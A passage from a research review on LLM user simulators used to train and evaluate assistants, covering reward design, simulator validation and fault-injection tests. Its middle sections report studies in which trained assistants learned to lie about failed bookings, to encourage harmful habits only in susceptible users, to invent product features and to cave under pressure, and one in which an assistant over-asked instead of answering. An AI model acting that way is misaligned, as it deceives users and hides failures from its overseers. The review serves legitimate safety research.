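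*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a related failure in agents that use tools. An agent trained with a very predictable simulator earned higher rewards, and sooner, than one whose simulator varied its replies. But the first agent's actual competence declined as it adapted to the simulator's quirks. Making the simulator's replies more random prevented the decline.

The best simulator for training may still work poorly in tests with a detailed goal. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), SFTUser-14B, apparently the simulator from Suh and colleagues, produced valid conversations for only 14.1% of the assigned intents, compared with 46.2% for a newer simulator that was also rewarded for conveying its task. Omitted details matter more when a program checks every detail than when judges are given only a general intent, as in Suh and colleagues' training.

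A simulator can also become less realistic as the assistant changes. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator along the way, whereas Phan and colleagues freeze MIMESIS before using it to train agents. If a trained assistant starts asking questions that no assistant asked in the recorded conversations, a frozen simulator has no human examples of how to respond.

### Rewarding what happens later in the conversation

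Role-playing simulators have produced assistants that people liked better. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o-mini play the user and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on documents, code and maths. Their reward for a conversation is

$$R = S - \min(\lambda n, 1) + J$$

$S$ measures the result against a reference, such as an existing article or the correct answer. The second term penalizes length, where $n$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) and $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. $J$ is a language model's score from 0 to 1 for how well the assistant engages the user.

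The researchers score a single reply by simulating several continuations of the conversation and averaging their rewards. A question can therefore be rewarded for the information it brings in later. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also removes common words, which the user never requested. Another asks about the user's preferences first. A judge that sees only the reply scores the code higher, but the averaged reward is higher for the question because it leads to a correct function.

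In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower with the trained assistant than with the original model. People also spent less time with it than with a version of the original model instructed to ask questions, which some users found repetitive.

This seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' result for basic role-play, which came from a similar writing task. But Wu and colleagues trained a larger assistant, told their simulator to imitate the user's earlier style, and rewarded results that matched a reference. Any of these could explain the difference, and neither study tested them separately. Together, the results suggest that a role-playing user can be good enough for training if the reward depends on more than a judge's impression.

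The trained assistant also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But it failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Charging the assistant for its questions

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalized assistants for asking needless questions. They rewrote precise programming and research tasks as vague requests and gave the precise versions only to the simulated user. A question is low-effort if the precise version answers it, medium-effort if the user has to say "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to look something up or investigate. The assistant receives a reward for completing the task and a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each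 medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. Another part of the reward depends on whether the assistant respects the user's preferences, such as answering all questions at the start.

When the researchers rewarded only task success, the assistant completed programming tasks about equally well, but its score for respecting preferences fell from 69.1 to 57.4. With the full reward, that score rose to 89.3. Learning to complete users' tasks therefore doesn't automatically teach an assistant to treat them well.

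Thirty-three programmers then rated assistants on 100 tasks. The trained assistant scored 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved barely more problems than the original (71% against 70%), so the programmers probably preferred how it communicated.

The study also exposed an error in the simulated verdicts. The assistant asked very few high-effort questions throughout training, but it asked real people more of them than the other assistants did. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort. A language model with the precise task in its prompt can answer at once, while a person may have to read the problem description and the code first.

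### Using the simulated user's own rating

In all three training studies, at least part of the reward comes from outside the simulated user. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulator produces the reward itself. Before each message, it writes a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a short description of its reaction, all hidden from the assistant.

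Private ratings are useful because users say little about their satisfaction. In the WildChat conversations the researchers used, a language model labelled 14% of user reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and 85% as neutral. A reward that counted only explicit praise or criticism would ignore most of the assistant's replies.

Naous and colleagues report that assistants trained on the simulator's ratings were about as good as those trained with an external judge, and that the training took less than half the computation. However, the simulator learned to rate from examples written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, because WildChat users had not recorded their thoughts. On held-out conversations, the largest simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with Gemini's. Both sets of ratings are a model's estimates of what users felt, so an assistant could learn to score well by Gemini's estimates without satisfying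 real users.

### Learning to manipulate susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence of harm. Simulated users gave replies a thumbs up or down, and training made the replies that got a thumbs up more likely. The assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the scenarios.

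In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a flight and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to react badly to hearing about it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users describe a harmful habit, such as drug use, and reward encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

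Real users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second scenario with mostly independent-minded users. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see an improvement, because the susceptible users are pleased.

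The researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users, and no real people took part. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

The remedies worked only partly:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Mix in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data | Little reduction in harm, but better scores on safety tests |
| Have another model remove harmful conversations before training | Less harm in several scenarios, but subtler manipulation in flight booking |

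With the second remedy, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather. This also avoided a thumbs down, and the filter was less likely to catch it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. To find such behaviour, a developer has to inspect conversations with the users who trigger it.

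Replacing simulated users with real ones would not remove the incentive for assistants to change correct answers under pressure. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the assistant persona that best resisted this pressure got lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three. Even a simulator that reproduced these ratings perfectly would train an assistant to give in.

### When the user gives the verdict

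The lie about the flight raises the assistant's rating because the user gives the rating before going to the airport. The rating therefore depends on what the user expects to happen, which the assistant can change without changing what actually happens.

Suppose a diner values a quiet evening at 1, a noisy one at −1 and not booking at 0. If $p$ is the probability of quiet that the diner believes and $q$ is the true probability, the average verdicts are

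$$V_{\text{now}} = 2p - 1 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{later}} = 2q - 1$$

If an assistant falsely tells a diner that a restaurant is quiet, $p$ rises to 0.9 although $q$ is only 0.2. The diner books, and the verdict is 0.8 at booking but −0.6 after the meal. If an honest assistant mentions the live band, the diner doesn't book, and the verdict is 0 both times. Training on immediate verdicts therefore favours the false promise, while training on later ones favours the honest answer.

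*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The simulated customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the assistant can see which of three products has it. One group of assistants learned from verdicts given right after the conversation. The other group learned from verdicts given after a language model had simulated the purchase and told the customer how it turned out.

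When the assistant was trained on immediate verdicts, customer satisfaction rose but the benefit to customers fell, in one case below what they would have had by buying nothing. The assistant claimed, for example, that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When it was trained on verdicts made with hindsight, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two kinds of assistant. They rated it once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

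| Training verdicts | Rating at once (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Benefit | Regretted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so an evaluator who asked for verdicts at the end of the conversation could not have told the assistants apart. The ratings given after the outcome differ greatly, but the study used prepared replies in only ten shopping scenarios, and participants didn't spend their own money.

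Even an imperfect simulation of the outcome can remove the incentive to lie. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulation's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant can't raise its reward by making false claims. This requires simulating the product without the assistant's claims, because a model that read "this television has 8K resolution" might simulate a satisfied owner.

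Hindsight is easiest to simulate when the outcome is a fact in a product table. It is much harder to predict what a student will understand a month after a lesson, or how advice will affect someone in distress. For such tasks, the simulated outcome may only be another model's opinion of the conversation.

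## How can a simulator be tested before its verdicts are used?

A developer first has to decide what the simulated verdicts need to get right. Zhang and Balog proposed a condition about order. Let $M(A, U)$ be the performance of assistant $A$ with real users, such as its success rate, and $M(A, U^*)$ its performance with simulated ones. If people put assistant 1 below assistant 2, the simulated users must do the same:

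$$M(A_1, U) < M(A_2, U) \implies M(A_1, U^*) < M(A_2, U^*)$$

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, object that very different simulators can meet this condition. Suppose two assistants succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. One simulator gives success rates of 5% and 80%, and another gives 15% and 25%. Both have the right order, but a developer who relied on the 80% would expect four times as many successes as real users get. Bernard and Balog therefore also require the scores to be close, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that depends on the purpose of the test:

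$$|M(A, U) - M(A, U^*)| \le \varepsilon$$

Simulated success rates that are close to the real ones don't guarantee the right order either. If two assistants succeed with 50% and 54% of real users, simulated rates of 53% and 51% are both within a tolerance of five points, but they reverse the order. Since each simulated rate can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the order is safe only when the simulated rates differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of five points, a developer could trust the order if the simulated rates differed by 12 points, but not if they differed by 7.

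Neither condition covers tests whose purpose is to find faults. Lu and colleagues want simulated customers to exercise as many of an assistant's tools as possible. If $q_i$ is the share of tool calls that go to tool $i$ out of $N$ tools, they calculate

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{-\sum_i q_i \log q_i}{\log N}$$

This is 0 if the assistant only ever uses one tool and 1 if it uses all of them equally often.

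### Similar behaviour and accurate results

Bernard and Balog also asked whether simulators that behave more like real users predict success rates better. In their view, a simulator used to train an assistant should aim to behave like real users, while one used to evaluate an assistant should aim to estimate its performance accurately. They built five simple simulators from recorded conversations on subjects such as bus times, restaurants and shopping. Each message is one of four moves, which are a query or feedback from the user and a request for information or an answer from the assistant. A simulator chooses its next move according to how often each move occurs in the recordings. Each simulator also has a personality, such as impatient and critical.

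The researchers then treated each of the five user populations in turn as the real one and compared the other four simulators with it. One simulator resembled the reference users more closely than another did on both measures of behaviour, but its success rate was off by 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for the other. Six of ten rank correlations between similarity and accuracy were negative.

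This result partly follows from the design. The formula that decided which conversations succeeded used the simulated user's patience and attitude, which the measures of behaviour ignore, so two simulators could make the same moves and have different success rates. Each correlation also covers only four simulators, and the researchers did not train any assistants. The study therefore shows that a simulator better suited to training, by their definition, can be worse for evaluation, but not how often this happens.

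Kantharuban and Mueller provide stronger evidence because they compared simulators with people on the same customer-service tasks. The assistant's success rate with people was 61%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the underlying model, the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* scored 0.89 for natural behaviour, while Kantharuban and Mueller's own simulator, CUE, scored 0.57. But the assistant's success rate differed from its rate with people by 34 points with those personas, 21 points with the same model and no persona, and 12 points with CUE. The personas' developers had optimised for the same categories of behaviour that the naturalness score uses, which may explain the high score but not the large gap in success rates.

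More realistic behaviour can still improve an estimate. In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) simulated people searching for information in conversation. They ranked twelve search systems by the simulated user's satisfaction with each system's top five passages, and compared this ranking with one based on relevance judgments from NIST, the US standards institute. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 on three yearly test collections. Among the six most similar systems in the earliest collection, it was only 0.33, which could be chance.

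The simulated user's persona contributed nothing to this agreement. On the earliest collection, a model that judged the same passages without a persona reached 0.79, while the model with a persona reached 0.72 when the researchers repeated the scoring. The ranking was good because the model could judge relevance, so it is not evidence that the simulated user behaved like a person.

The simulated user's behaviour affected the scores when it had to write the search queries. With an ordinary prompt, it wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users. On one collection, real users' queries found almost nothing relevant, with an average score of 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the simulated user's queries scored 0.15. A developer who required at least 0.05 would have released a system that failed its users. Asking the simulator to be brief removed only about a third of the error.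 After Zerhoudi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on real messages, its queries scored 0.03, close to the real figure. The systems ranked in the same order whichever simulator wrote the queries, so the more realistic simulator corrected only the scores.

The "real" messages in this study came from the organisers of the test collections, who may not search the way the public does. On an easier collection, none of the simulators had a detectable error of this kind.

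### Ten deliberate faults

Few developers have human results for every assistant they test, so they often rely on general measures of a simulator's quality. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether such measures detect serious faults. They replayed real work sessions with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user, then replayed the same sessions with the same assistants after adding one fault to the simulator's set-up. A useful measure should give the faulty version a lower score.

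The researchers tested suites of measures adapted from three earlier projects: SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, which reconstructs developers' sessions with coding assistants. They counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a suite gave the faulty version a reliably lower score, meaning that the whole 95% interval for the decrease was above zero. They made this comparison for single conversations and for groups of 100.

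| The simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| favours one assistant | missed | missed | missed |
| stays dissatisfied even with good work | detected | detected | detected |
| approves broken work | detected | missed | missed |
| stops after about half as many messages as the real user | missed | missed | detected |
| states all requirements in the first two messages | detected | detected | detected |
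| pursues a different goal | missed | detected | missed |
| loses its list of constraints | missed | missed | detected |
| writes in a different style | detected | missed | detected |
| debugs for the assistant | detected | detected | detected |
| switches to another language | detected | detected | missed |
| **Faults detected** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

An evaluator who ran all three suites would have detected nine of the ten faults. They would have missed favouritism, in which the simulated user keeps its goal and style but excuses one assistant's errors and accepts its imperfect work. This fault is especially harmful when a developer wants to compare assistants. A single conversation may look normal, because some real users are lenient too, so the fault is only visible when someone compares how the simulated user treats different assistants.

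Detection is also a low standard, because a suite with many measures has many chances to detect a fault and some of the decreases were tiny. When the simulated user lost its constraints, the relevant SWE-Together measure fell by only 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A suite can give a faulty simulator a higher total even when one of its measures detects the fault. When the simulated user approved broken work, the combined scores of all three suites rose. In the version of SWE-Together used here, fewer corrections and less frustration count as better, so a simulated user who accepts everything scores well. VISTA uses a language model to judge whether each message is consistent with the user's profile, goal and knowledge, without comparing it with what real people wrote. A simulated customer who is happy with everything may rarely contradict that profile, goal or knowledge. A developer who chose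 the simulator with the highest total could therefore choose one that approves broken work.

Reading the conversations isn't a reliable safeguard either. Two people looked at pairs of replays and tried to identify the faulty one. They were right 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 53% when the fault was favouritism, and only 68% even when it was a switch of language.

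### Three levels of comparison

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite, which detected all ten faults. It compares simulated users with real ones at three levels.

*Ranking agreement* measures whether simulated users and a reference put the assistants in the same order, and whether the differences between the assistants' scores are similar. The researchers first standardise both sets of scores so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $d$ is the average absolute difference between an assistant's two standardised scores, then

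$$\text{ranking agreement} = \frac{1}{2}\left[100\max(0, \tau) + 100\max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{d}{2/\sqrt{\pi}}\right)\right]$$

The constant $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 1.13, is the average difference between two unrelated standardised scores if they follow a normal distribution. The second half of the score is therefore about zero for a simulator whose scores are unrelated to the reference. Standardising also removes the overall level, so a simulator that scores every assistant 30 points above the reference is not penalised. This measure tests more than Zhang and Balog's condition requires, but it doesn't test the closeness that Bernard and Balog ask for.

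*Population-level fidelity* compares simulated users as a group with real ones. It is the average of four scores, which cover

- the mix of messages, such as bug reports, refinements and new tasks;
- five simple statistics, including message length and the number of messages;
- how much more often users respond negatively after a technical error;
- the share of key information that comes from the user rather than the assistant.

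The score for reactions to errors is lenient. If real users are 30 percentage points more likely to respond negatively after an error, and simulated users don't react to errors at all, the simulator still gets 85 out of 100.

*Trace-level fidelity* compares each replay with the session it represents. Language models judge whether the simulated user kept the original goal and explicit requirements, wrote like the real person, and assessed the work as that person did.

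A fault can raise the score at one level while lowering it at another. The unmodified simulator wrote more messages than real users, so cutting its sessions short made the simulated users look more human as a group. The score for the mix of messages rose by 18 points, and overall population-level fidelity rose by nearly 8. But they had less chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections. The trace-level measure of constraints only just detected this problem, favouring the normal replay in 56% of pairs.

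Approving broken work had a similar effect when only some of the simulated users did it. When a quarter of the replays were faulty, the faulty group scored better than the normal group in 86% of comparisons on the measure based on the mix of messages. The unmodified simulator probably complained more than real people, so a few users who approved everything brought the average closer to the human one. When all the replays were faulty, the normal group always scored better on the same measure.

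The trace-level judges can also be too strict. One real user wanted to start a YouTube channel, had no topic in mind, and accepted the assistant's suggestion of alternate history. In the replay, the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The replay scored full marks on VISTA's measure of goal consistency and SWE-Together's measure of intent, but the judge in the researchers' own suite rated it as major drift. An assistant with different ideas might have led the real user to a different topic too, so the full marks may have been right.

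The score of ten out of ten is not an independent result, because the researchers designed the suite in response to the gaps they had found, and some of its measures correspond directly to a fault. For example, one measure covers constraints, and one of the faults is that constraints are removed. For an independent result, another team would have to test the suite with faults that its designers did not choose.

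The suite is also much better at detecting a broken simulator than at finding individual broken conversations. For five faults that mainly affect single replays, the best trace-level measure gave a normal replay a higher score than a faulty one in 62% of comparisons. A threshold that accepted 5% of the faulty replays would accept only 10% of the normal ones. Ranking agreement distinguished groups with favouritism from groups without it in 99% of comparisons when all of the favoured assistant's replays were faulty, but in only 69% when a quarter were.

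### Six simulators on 351 sessions

The researchers used the suite to compare six simulators on the same 351 real sessions. Three of the simulators used the researchers' own method with different underlying models. The total in the last column is the geometric mean of the scores for the three levels, so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Population-level fidelity | Trace-level fidelity | Total |
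|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own method, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Own method, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Own method, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

A different simulator did best at each level: SimulatorArena's method at ranking the assistants, Claude Sonnet 5 at matching real users as a group, and Terra at matching individual users. A developer who wants to compare assistants might therefore prefer SimulatorArena's method. Sonnet 5 has the higher total, but its one-point lead means little.

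The ranking agreement scores are based on nine assistants, which form 36 pairs. SimulatorArena's method put 30 pairs in the right order, and Sonnet 5's tau of 0.44 corresponds to 26, assuming no ties. A random order would get 18 pairs right on average, at least 26 right about 6% of the time, and at least 30 right about 0.6% of the time. SimulatorArena's result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its advantage over Sonnet 5 is only four pairs, and a different set of nine assistants could reverse it. The published figures also imply that the two simulators were about equally good at reproducing the differences between assistants, since SimulatorArena got roughly 47 points on that half of the score and Sonnet 5 got roughly 50.

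The reference ranking comes from a large sample, about 1,000 other real sessions per assistant, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the users' reactions in both the real and the simulated sessions. If it tends to label a resigned "ok" as approval, it will do so in both, and the two rankings may agree even though both are wrong. The same model wrote the profiles for the researchers' own simulators, and the simulator with the highest total runs on a newer model from the same family.

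Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also have an interest in the result, since they developed both the suite and three of the six simulators. A rival method came first for ranking agreement, which counts in the suite's favour. Still, a comparison by a team with no simulator of its own would be more convincing, especially if people rather than a language model judged the real sessions.

### A procedure for developers

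A developer can check a simulator with reasonable effort before using its verdicts. The first step is to write down whether the verdicts only have to rank the assistants correctly or must also give accurate success rates. If success rates matter, the developer has to set a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

The next step is to run several simulators, built on models from different developers, on the same tasks. One should be a plain model without a persona, because in Kantharuban and Mueller's study such a model came closer to the human success rate than some of the elaborate simulators did. If assistant A beats assistant B with one simulator and loses with another, the developer shouldn't choose between them on simulated verdicts alone. Even simulators that all agree may share a fault, so the developer also needs to test the assistants in some conversations with people.

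The human sample can be much smaller than the simulated one, but it should use the same tasks, cover every domain and difficulty, and include at least two assistants. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error in percentage points is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent conversations. The margin is about 10 points with 100 conversations and about 5 with 400. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, 400 conversations would cost between $2,100 and $2,600. Splitting them among four domains and three levels of difficulty leaves about 33 per combination, with a margin of 17 points. That is enough to reveal a large problem in one domain but not a small one.

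Some tasks should go to two people each, because the difference between them shows how much disagreement is normal. When Kantharuban and Mueller tested CUE on SimulatorArena's writing tasks, the quality scores of the best version's documents differed from those of the matching human documents by 2.21 points out of 10. Documents by two people on the same task differed by 0.85 to 1.48 points, so the simulator was clearly worse than a second person on this measure. For interaction quality, the same version differed by 1.33 points, within the human range of 0.87 to 1.50.

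If the developer uses the human sample to pick the best of several simulators, part of the winner's advantage will be luck. It is safer to choose the simulator with one half of the sample and measure its error with the other half.

The developer can then add a few deliberate faults to the simulator. For the restaurant assistants, these might be a diner who accepts any confirmed booking, one who forgets about step-free access, and one who excuses B's mistakes. If the measures barely change, they would probably also miss such faults when they occur naturally. To look for favouritism, the developer has to compare simulated and human verdicts separately for each assistant, because an average over all assistants can hide it.

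The report should give separate results for behaviour, outcomes and ratings. Suppose that simulated diners write twice as much as real ones, overstate assistant A's success rate by 4 points and B's by 12, and rate both a point too generously. A single quality score would hide the gap between the two success-rate errors, which matters most when choosing between A and B. Separate results would show the developer that the simulation favours B by 8 points, so a narrow win for B would not be evidence that B is better.

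These results apply only to assistants similar to the ones people tried. If a new version of A behaves very differently, for instance by asking many more questions, the developer needs a new human sample, at least for the tasks the change affects.
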